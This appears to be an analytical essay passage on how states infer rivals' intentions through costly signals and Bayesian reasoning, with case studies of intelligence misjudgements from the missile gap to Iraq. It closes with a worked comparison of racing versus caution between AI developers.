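Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each one peaceful or hostile payoffs, paid in real money. Players knew the chance that their partner was peaceful (a third, a half or two-thirds) but not which kind of partner they had. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much.

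As Kydd predicted, peaceful pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had middling stakes. Cooperation was also better evidence of peaceful motives when more was at risk, with peaceful players making fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But trust grew much less than the model predicted. When players began with little trust, 60–80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with middling stakes in the first.

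Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, because a rational state cannot ignore informative signals, but that it may partly describe how people behave. This is a fair reading of the results, but students playing for a dollar are weak evidence of how government leaders behave. Unlike governments, the players could not talk to each other, and they had much less to fear from a mistake.

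### Gestures that leave a state exposed

A state that wants to prove it is peaceful may have to give up forces it needs for protection. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that defensive realists have overlooked how often this happens. Reassurance is no easier even under the conditions they consider most favourable, in which defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. When defence works better, greedy states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them reveals little. If 90% of hostile states and 95% of peaceful ones would build fortifications, a new line of forts is no more informative than a peaceful speech. A peaceful state would have to make a much larger concession to distinguish itself from a hostile one.

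Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has an advantage. He illustrates this with the Anglo-German naval race, Gorbachev's arms control policies and Khrushchev's earlier troop cuts. Khrushchev was relying more heavily on nuclear missiles when he cut troops, so Western governments could easily see the cuts as a way to save money rather than a sign of peaceful aims.

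Jervis had called the same conditions doubly stable. He and Montgomery can both be right, because a state that can easily defend itself has less need to know what its rival wants. Montgomery's argument matters more when attack is easy, since states then most need reassurance and risk the most by offering it. Kydd's remedy is to start with a small concession, which is possible when the concession can be divided. For example, a government can scrap missiles ten at a time, but it cannot give up half of the only pass through a mountain border.

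### Rosato's case against reading intentions

Rosato doubts that even well-chosen gestures can reveal much. His 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, summarises the argument of *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*. Only a few people in any government know its plans for using force against a major rival, and they want to keep those plans secret. Other governments must therefore rely on second-hand evidence, such as a state's political system, declarations and past behaviour. Rosato argues that all this evidence fits both peaceful and aggressive plans.

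Great powers rarely disarm much, because disarming may leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. They also need different weapons for different tasks, so they can't choose weapons just to reassure others. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Joining an international institution also shows little about a powerful state's motives, because it can break the rules. The United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against other states, so Rosato goes too far when he says that major security institutions have not required members to renounce force. But the permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties against themselves, so great powers risk little by signing.

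Hostile and peaceful states both have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may pretend to be peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter attack. Their behavior would then look much the same, so observing it would barely change a government's Bayesian estimate of whether its rival is hostile.

Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen responded to Rosato's challenge in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Haas and Owen study the role of ideology in relations between states.

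Glaser's and Kydd's theories require much less confidence than the level Rosato says governments cannot reach. In the example, the government still cannot be sure that its rival is peaceful after the rival accepts the arms cut, because a fifth of hostile states would accept it too. But a 0.16 probability that the rival is hostile is low enough to change what the government should do. To show that governments cannot learn from such acts, Rosato would have to establish that hostile states are about as likely to perform them as peaceful ones, which is a much stronger claim than that both sometimes do.

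Haas and Owen study ideology, a form of evidence that does not depend on gestures. Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by governments whose ideology is far from their own, and Owen argues that liberal democracies tend to trust states they regard as liberal. Rosato objects that Germany, which he counts as a liberal great power, fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, and that nationalism divides states even when they share an ideology. The German example is weak because the chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament, and many people in Britain and the United States did not consider Germany liberal. Rosato's point about nationalism is stronger, but it shows only that a shared ideology is imperfect evidence.

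In *Against Optimism*, a 2021 chapter that answers his critics at greater length, Rosato rejects the argument that several weak clues can add up to a reliable judgement. Suppose that 60% of hostile states and 80% of peaceful ones would give a certain reassuring sign. One such sign lowers the probability of hostility from 40% to only 33%, but five lower it to 14% if they are independent. A hostile government running a peace campaign might arrange all five together, in which case they are worth little more than one. Clues from people who do not take orders from the government, such as legislators debating a budget, are therefore more useful than another friendly statement from its leader.

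In the book containing this chapter, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato examines pairs of states that other scholars have said trusted each other. The pairs are Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, France and Germany from 1919 to 1930, Japan and the United States over the same period, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that all of them remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security.

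Rosato chose cases that ought to favour his critics, which strengthens his finding. But states that are unsure of a rival's motives can still vary in how fiercely they compete. Britain withdrew its last army garrisons from Canada in about 1906, even though the United States was becoming much stronger. Britain had other reasons to withdraw, including the growing threat from Germany, but it did not act as though an American attack were likely.

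### When a peaceful rival may change

Rosato shares Mearsheimer's worry that a rival's intentions can change, and considers this an even greater problem than judging what the rival wants now. Suppose the government has estimated a probability of 0.16 that its rival is hostile, and that a peaceful rival has a 5% chance of turning hostile each year. The probability that the rival is still peaceful after ten years is 0.84 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.50, so the probability that it is hostile has risen to about 0.50. The probability that it is hostile passes the break-even value of 0.22 during the second year. If a hostile rival also had a 5% chance of becoming peaceful each year, the probability of hostility after ten years would be about 0.38, still well above 0.22.

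These figures hold only if the government learns nothing more in those ten years. But it can keep watching and repeat its tests, so its safety depends on whether it can reverse its restraint in time. If it could rebuild its forces in two years and a newly hostile rival would need three years of visible preparation before attacking, the government could wait for signs of trouble. If rebuilding took five years, it would have to start before those signs appeared. Rosato's argument is therefore a good reason to keep factories and experienced officers that the state could not quickly replace, but a weaker reason to keep a large army ready at all times.

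### Doubts about what the other side believes

Two states can fail to cooperate even after each has correctly judged that the other wants only security. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models states that are unsure about the offence-defence balance rather than about each other's motives. If offence has the advantage, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. If defence has the advantage, each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Each state has its own estimate of the balance, and even a very small error in these estimates can prevent cooperation.

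For example, suppose defence has the advantage and each state gets 12 if both cooperate and 8 if both arm. A state that arms alone gets 9, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. Each should then cooperate only if it is at least 73% sure that the other will.

A state that estimates offence to have a clear advantage will arm. A state whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence does not know its rival's estimate, but thinks it equally likely to be more or less favourable to defence than its own. If it is less favourable, the rival will arm. This state therefore sees only about a 50% chance of cooperation, which is not enough, so it arms too. The same reasoning then leads a state with a slightly more favourable estimate to arm. Under Acharya and Ramsay's assumptions, this continues without end, so both states arm even when each is certain that defence has the advantage and certain that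 the other knows it.

Friendly talk doesn't solve the problem in the analysed versions of the model. A state that intends to arm still gains if its rival cooperates, so it has reason to make the same promises as a state that intends to cooperate.

With the payoffs above, a state whose estimate favoured defence by 100 times the largest possible error would need a chain of more than 200 steps of reasoning to decide to arm. No cabinet reasons like this, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. The result also depends on the payoffs. If arming were worth only 4 whatever the other state did, each state would need to be only 33% sure that the other would not arm, and they could cooperate.

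Acharya and Ramsay say that their model fits the uncertainty about military technology before the First World War, but not the situation before the Second, when the problem was Germany's aims. They also leave out costly signals, which they suspect would often work. Yoder and Haynes point to the same omission and conclude that the model does not refute Kydd. The model does show that learning a rival's motives may not be enough, because each state may also need to know that the other expects it to cooperate. Public agreements and regular inspections can therefore be useful even between governments that already think well of each other.

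### How governments have read their rivals

Kydd's and Rosato's arguments are mainly about what governments could learn from the evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, investigates which evidence governments actually used. She studied British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

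If offensive realists were right, leaders would infer a rival's intentions from its military power. In all three cases, political leaders gave more weight to their existing beliefs and their impressions of foreign leaders. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, repeatedly referred to Adolf Hitler's private assurances, which should count for almost nothing by the standard of costly signals. Meeting Gorbachev helped transform Reagan's view of Soviet aims.

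Leaders responded to some costly actions, but they often disagreed about what those actions meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's beliefs, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to think the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still considered the Soviet Union expansionist after Gorbachev had made large concessions.

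Bayes' rule allows for some of this disagreement. Another minister might also start at 0.40 but think that 65% of hostile states would accept the arms cut, because they expect to cheat or need the money. The rival's acceptance would then lower that minister's estimate of the probability of hostility only to 0.38. Officials can therefore see the same act, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to arm. But someone who would explain away any concession has stopped learning from the rival's behaviour. Yarhi-Milo found that neither Vance nor Weinberger changed his mind while in office.

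Intelligence services relied much more on military capabilities, which they had the most experience measuring. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they judged the likelihood of war largely from such estimates. American analysts sometimes assumed Soviet intentions when they projected future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those same projections.

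Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether these judgements were correct, and all her cases involve Western democracies assessing non-democratic governments. Her findings count against the claim that leaders generally assume the worst, but they also pose a difficulty for Kydd and Glaser, because a state that scraps missiles to reassure a rival may persuade the rival's analysts but not its president. A personal meeting may be more persuasive, but a dishonest leader can also make a good impression in person.

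In a political science conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) looked for similar patterns across many countries. A plant that enriches uranium can supply power stations or bombs, so other governments have to judge what its owner intends. Fuhrmann studied countries that had such plants, or plants that extract plutonium, but had not openly tested a nuclear weapon. For each year from 1945 to 2000, he recorded whether a neighbour or a major power threatened, displayed or used force against them.

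Fuhrmann considered three costly signals. A leader could announce an intention to build nuclear weapons, which invites sanctions or attack. A country could ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Or it could invest heavily in nuclear power, which would make its sensitive plants easier to explain. Fuhrmann also recorded whether the country's leader had once taken part in a rebellion against the government, because other leaders might expect a former rebel to take risks and break rules.

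In a simple comparison, disputes were about twice as common after an announcement and about 40% less common for countries that had ratified the treaty. Neither relationship was statistically significant once Fuhrmann accounted for factors such as distance, military power and past conflict. The relationship between disputes and nuclear power wasn't significant either. Disputes were still 67% more likely when a former rebel led the country, but this effect disappeared among countries that were already rivals.

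Fuhrmann's finding is weak evidence that costly signals fail. He measured disputes, not beliefs, and a government may be convinced that a country wants the bomb but decide not to threaten it. His estimate of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is also imprecise, and is compatible with ratification reducing the odds of a dispute by more than 40% or raising them by 60%. Countries did not ratify at random either. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all joined the treaty and still attracted suspicion, so membership alone could not reassure their opponents.

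The finding about former rebels fits better with Yarhi-Milo's evidence that governments pay close attention to individual leaders. Governments may have good reason to do so. Fuhrmann cites research showing that former rebels behave more aggressively in office, on average, and a leader cannot easily invent or erase a rebel past to mislead a rival.

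## How estimates of rivals have gone wrong in both directions

Archives, inspectors and defectors have sometimes later shown whether a government judged its rival correctly. Governments have feared weapons that did not exist and missed preparations that were well under way. The United States made both mistakes about the Soviet Union within ten years.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies knew little about how many missiles would follow. The former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in December they forecast up to 500 by the middle of 1961. The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs that year.

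Garthoff blames the overestimate of Soviet missiles on poor information and a preference for worst-case assumptions. Analysts thought these assumptions prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than the country needed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that analysts were projecting how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, not how many they probably would. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

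The Soviets paused their missile tests for a long time in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought they had finished testing and were deploying missiles in quantity. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the missile had unsolved problems. The pause was weak evidence by itself because it fitted both theories.

Siberia was too large to search quickly. According to Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, American intelligence could not definitively rule out hidden missiles there until a satellite mission in late 1961. That September, the agencies had already cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

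Over the next few years the forecasts became much too low, as Garthoff's figures show:

| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| December 1960 (Air Force only) | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | About 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 209 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

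A forecast can be several times too high even if no single assumption in it is wildly off. Suppose analysts think that a rival has four missile factories, that each will make two missiles a month for 24 months, and that half the missiles will reach a launch site. They would forecast 4 × 2 × 24 × 0.5, or 96, missiles at launch sites. If they then raise every figure by half to be safe, to six factories, three missiles a month, 36 months and 75%, the forecast becomes 486, about five times as high.

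If each of the four cautious figures has a one-in-five chance of being reached, and the errors are independent, the chance of reaching all four is one in 625. Other combinations, such as one huge error and three small ones, could also reach 486 missiles. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total chance of reaching 486 is about 5%. The analysts meant to guard against a danger with a one-in-five chance, but the one they guarded against was much less likely than they realized.

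But the errors may have a common cause. A rival that had ordered a crash programme would probably build more factories and run them harder, and the chance of 486 missiles could then approach one in five. Analysts who combine several cautious guesses should therefore explain what would make them all true at once.

### McNamara's insurance

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks of taking office he found that the gap was the reverse of what people believed. By his recollection, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

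The administration went on building missiles anyway, and McNamara defended this policy in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (September 1967). By then the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Its forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara calculated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it".

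McNamara explained that in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but enough industry to build many. Washington could not be sure they wouldn't, so it built up a large force as insurance. He admitted that the United States would not have needed so many weapons if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and he warned that each side's build-up provoked the other's.

This was a better argument than the one behind the missile gap. McNamara knew that the Soviet force was small, but missiles and submarines take years to build, so he was preparing for what it might become. The force did grow, as he had thought it might, but he recognised that the American build-up may have been one of the reasons. Garthoff says that intelligence analysts almost never considered this possibility, because they treated Soviet plans as fixed and asked only what those plans were.

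The low forecasts of the mid-1960s came from a different assumption, that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and that a few hundred would do. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had already chosen to build more than 1,000. The analysts had replaced a frightening assumption about Soviet aims with a reassuring one, and had little direct evidence for either.

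### Team B

By the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the president thought the official estimates were still too complacent. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a panel known as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examine the same secret information. The panel's task was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested. Its report, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked members with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat.

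Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. It pointed to Soviet civil defence and more than 700 command posts and other sites built to withstand nuclear attack, and concluded that the Soviets meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. A government that only feared nuclear war might have built the same shelters. Team B had other evidence, including Soviet military writings, but it treated the shelters as clear proof of intent.

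Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. American missile submarines were safe because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. Team B believed that the Soviets had invested heavily in detecting submarines without using sound, and called the absence of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans knowing.

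When analysts search for a rival's secret weapon and find nothing, they should normally think it less likely that the weapon exists. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that it exists, and a 60% chance that they would miss it if it did. Out of 100 such cases, they would find nothing in 18 where the weapon exists and in all 70 where it does not. After finding nothing, they should lower the probability from 30% to 18/88, or about 20%. If the rival hides things so well that a search would always fail, the probability should stay at 30%. It should rise only if finding nothing is somehow more likely when the weapon exists than when it does not.

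Garthoff, who had worked on the official estimates, judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. The submarine threat never appeared. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235. Team B also saw no economic limit on the Soviet build-up, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

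Earlier reviewers were more divided. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft by the intelligence community's own staff in the CIA's archive, criticized Team B's view as "asserted, not documented" but accepted that mirror-imaging had distorted the estimates of the 1960s. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* still credited Team B with exposing this habit. Team B had therefore found a real fault in the estimates but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

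A Senate committee's review, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), declined to judge who was right about the Soviets, but found that the choice of members had settled the outcome in advance. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. The estimates had been too low for years, so he thought it reasonable to recruit people who doubted them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics about the missile gap. His argument justifies inviting pessimists to make their case, but not counting their agreement as extra evidence, since they already agreed when the exercise began.

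### The war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders also feared a surprise nuclear attack, and in 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Project RYaN to detect preparations for one. Officers abroad had to look for signs such as lights on late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Soviet leaders could then take these reports as confirmation of their fears.

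In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general who oversaw air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. NATO was not planning an attack, so any Soviet fear that the exercise was cover for one was mistaken.

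Historians disagree about how much the Soviets feared an American attack during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. A secret report for the president in 1990, published by the National Security Archive in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". But Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that the alliance's observers watched the exercise calmly and that Project RYaN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was nowhere near operational. Both accounts may be partly right, since Soviet leaders could have feared an attack within a few years without expecting one that week. The CIA played down the danger in a 1984 review. If the 1990 report is nearer the truth, American officials underestimated how much they frightened the Soviets.

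### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda leaders. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. Suskind thought this principle guided much of what the administration did next, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

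In the original payoff table, a government that sees a 1% chance of hostility expects a loss of 1 from restraint and about 20 from arming. Arming at 1% would make sense only if restraint towards a hostile rival led to a loss of more than 2,010, about twenty times the figure in the table. A nuclear explosion in a city might well be that bad. But Cheney's rule leaves out the loss from the response, which is small for an extra border check and enormous for an invasion.

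In an official estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied on Iraq's record of deception, on aluminium tubes it had tried to buy, and on an informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets than for enriching uranium, and the State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

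United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but officials who were sure the weapons existed took this as proof that Iraq had hidden them well. After the invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and that only some old munitions remained. Saddam Hussein had been slow to dispel the suspicion of hidden weapons partly because he wanted to deter Iran.

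In a 2004 inquiry, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised what it called layering, in which analysts build one judgement on another and forget how uncertain the first one was. If a conclusion depends on four steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones are true, its probability is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, but analysts who treat each step as settled will present the conclusion as nearly certain.

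Iraq's earlier success at concealment made these errors more likely. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. They corrected for that underestimate, much as Team B had corrected for earlier ones, but Iraq had since changed.

### Israel before October 1973

Israeli military intelligence had a well-established theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory was based on good evidence, including secret documents from a well-placed Egyptian informant. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war without waiting for those weapons.

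Israel had many warnings of war by the autumn of 1973. Egypt and Syria massed troops near the front lines. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. A junior Israeli intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's military exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on. On 4 October, Soviet advisers' families began leaving Egypt and Syria. Israeli analysts explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise and the Syrian ones as defensive, and on 5 October they still thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, when Israel had only begun to call up its reserves. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

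Each explanation was plausible alone, but analysts who explain away ambiguous reports one at a time never account for their combined weight. A single such report should not overturn a well-supported theory, but a series of them should weaken it. If each of five independent warnings is twice as likely before a war as in peacetime, together they multiply the odds of war by 32, raising an initial probability of 5% to about 63%.

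A false alarm the previous spring had also made the theory harder to challenge. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, had responded to Egyptian preparations by calling up some reserves and taking other expensive precautions. Military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, and none came. The analysts gained a reputation for keeping calm, which they used in October to reassure others.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

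President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of such weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that it set up in 1973. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

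In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States accused the Soviets of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found plausible. He later led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Vaccine laboratories can look much like weapons laboratories, and satellite photographs that would reveal a missile silo showed little of what went on inside them.

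Many Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) reports that American counter-intelligence fed Moscow false hints of a secret programme, though it is unclear how much these influenced Soviet leaders. In December 1991, Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no evidence of an American weapons programme. The visit helped persuade him to leave the Soviet programme, and he emigrated to the United States in 1992.

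Under the same treaty, the Americans underestimated a vast Soviet programme, while the Soviets believed that an American programme that had ended was still running. Soviet scientists who assumed that the Americans were cheating could think of their own work as defence. Proof of American compliance might have removed that excuse, but it might not have stopped the Soviet programme. According to Alibek, some officials wanted the delegation to report that the Americans had a weapons programme, regardless of what it found.

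### Signs of a bad estimate

Some of these mistakes were visible at the time to anyone who asked the right question.

| Warning sign | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Finding nothing makes analysts more suspicious | Team B on submarine detection; Iraq | What result would have lowered the estimate? |
| Analysts infer aims from weapons or shelters | Team B on civil defence | Would a frightened state have built the same things? |
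| One figure contains several cautious guesses | The missile gap | What is the figure if every guess is the most likely one? |
| Analysts explain away each contrary report separately | Israel in 1973 | How likely are all the reports together if the theory is right? |
| Collectors look only for alarming signs | Project RYaN | Who is reporting signs of peace? |
| Analysts assume the rival reasons as they do | Missile forecasts of the mid-1960s | What do the rival's own plans and writings suggest? |

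These signs show that the evidence supports an estimate less strongly than the analysts behind it think. The estimate may still be true. Iraq really had hidden weapons before 1991, and the Soviet Union really did hide a weapons programme in civilian laboratories.

### Betts on routine worst-case analysis

After a surprise attack, critics often say that intelligence agencies should have assumed the worst. The political scientist Richard Betts rejected this as a standard procedure in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that preparing for everything a rival could do is too expensive, and that it may bring on the danger it is meant to guard against, through an arms race or a spiral of mobilisation. If analysts always predict the worst, leaders also learn to ignore them, even when a warning is real. In the Team B review, Senator Gary Hart saw value in worst-case analysis but thought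 that a president also needs to know what is likely to happen.

The best defence of worst-case planning is that some precautions are so small a burden compared with the disaster they prevent that they are worth taking even when the disaster is very unlikely. In October 1973, Israeli leaders could have accepted that war was unlikely and still mobilised if they had set a lower threshold for acting.

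This defence works best for reversible precautions that do not threaten the rival. Even a defensive call-up can alarm a neighbour, and repeated call-ups exhaust an army and strain its budget. But the defence does answer much of Betts's objection, because analysts can go on giving honest probabilities while leaders decide how large a safety margin to add. If both add a margin, the country guards twice against the same risk, and nobody knows how large the total margin is.

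### Which error is more common

Famous cases cannot show whether governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals more often. Even if a government had exaggerated threats fifty times and missed them five times, a historian could still write a book with three chapters on each kind of error. Historians also rarely write about estimates that were correct.

A surprise attack exposes an underestimate within hours, while an overestimate may stay hidden until archives open decades later. Some errors never come to light. If a state arms and no attack follows, the weapons may have deterred the rival, or the rival may never have meant to attack. Similarly, a secret programme that nobody discovers is never counted as an underestimate.

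A complete series of forecasts is better evidence. Garthoff's review of the 1950s shows that American analysts erred in both directions, even about the same kind of weapon. They expected the Soviets to have 700–800 heavy bombers, but the Soviets never had more than 150, not counting about 50 fitted out as tankers. In the same years they expected about 700 medium bombers, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many.

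The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, later compared official claims about American nuclear forces and the Soviet threat to them with the underlying data, and found errors that ran mostly in one direction. Senator John Glenn observed at a 1993 hearing that all the errors favoured buying more weapons (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad*, 1994). But the audit covered programmes that the Pentagon wanted Congress to fund, so officials had a reason to exaggerate. Officials hoping to save a treaty or avoid a costly mobilisation might have a reason to understate the threat.

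## What a careless rival means for one's own speed and safety

A hostile state can gain from attacking a rival, but a careless AI developer gains nothing from its own accidents and would probably be among the first to suffer if it lost control of a powerful system. Bad intentions therefore do not imply bad safety practices. A government that hoped to dominate its neighbours with AI would need the AI to follow orders, so it would have a strong reason to test the AI's obedience.

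A state may want its rival's safeguards to work even if it dislikes the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

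A developer that fears a careless rival can try to finish first, but hurrying makes its own system more dangerous whether or not the rival is careless. A state that buys weapons because it fears attack is at least protected by them if its rival proves hostile.

### When going faster lowers the total risk

Suppose two developers are racing to build a system so powerful that the race ends when one of them finishes. One developer can work carefully or quickly.

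| | Chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Going carefully** | 50% | 5% |
| **Going fast** | 70% | 20% |

Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if the rival wins. If the first developer goes carefully, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5*r*, or 0.025 + 0.5*r*. If it goes fast, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3*r*, or 0.14 + 0.3*r*. The two are equal when 0.2*r* = 0.115, so going fast lowers the total risk only if *r* exceeds 57.5%.

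Rushing lowers the total risk only if the rival is much more careless than the first developer would be in a hurry. If the rival's risk is 40%, twice that of the first developer's rushed system, the total is 22.5% with care and 26% with speed. Rushing makes the rival less likely to win, but it also makes the developer's own wins four times as dangerous, including those it would have had anyway.

Assuming the worst about a rival can change a developer's choice from care to speed. A developer that thinks the rival's risk is equally likely to be 20% or 80% should use the average, 50%, and go carefully. If it assumes 80% instead, the total risk is 42.5% with care and 38% with speed, so it goes fast.

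This assumes that the rival carries on as before. If the rival speeds up in response, the first developer might have only a 55% chance of winning by going fast. The total risk would then be 0.11 + 0.45*r*. Even if the rival were certain to cause a catastrophe if it won, the total risk would be 56% for going fast and 52.5% for going carefully. Going fast never lowers the risk in this case, even without counting any extra danger from the rival's own haste.

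The calculation changes if the rival was going to speed up anyway. Suppose the careful developer would then have a 35% chance of winning if it stayed careful and a 55% chance if it also went fast. The break-even value of *r* falls to about 46%. The developer therefore needs to know both how careless the rival is and whether its own haste would cause the rival to speed up.

Going fast also helps only if winning can stop the rival from releasing its own system. If a defeated rival would still release its system half the time, the break-even value rises from the original 57.5% to 73%. If it would always do so, going fast cannot lower the total risk.

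### Fear of accidents and fear of domination

A state may also race because it dreads losing to a rival whose AI works perfectly. To include this, let a catastrophe cost 100 and let losing to a rival that succeeds safely cost *d*. Going carefully now has an expected loss of 2.5 + 50*r* + 0.5*d*(1 − *r*), and going fast has one of 14 + 30*r* + 0.3*d*(1 − *r*). If the rival does not respond, the break-even points are as follows:

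| Cost of losing to a rival that succeeds safely | Going fast is better if the rival's risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 40 | 29% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 57.5 | 0% |

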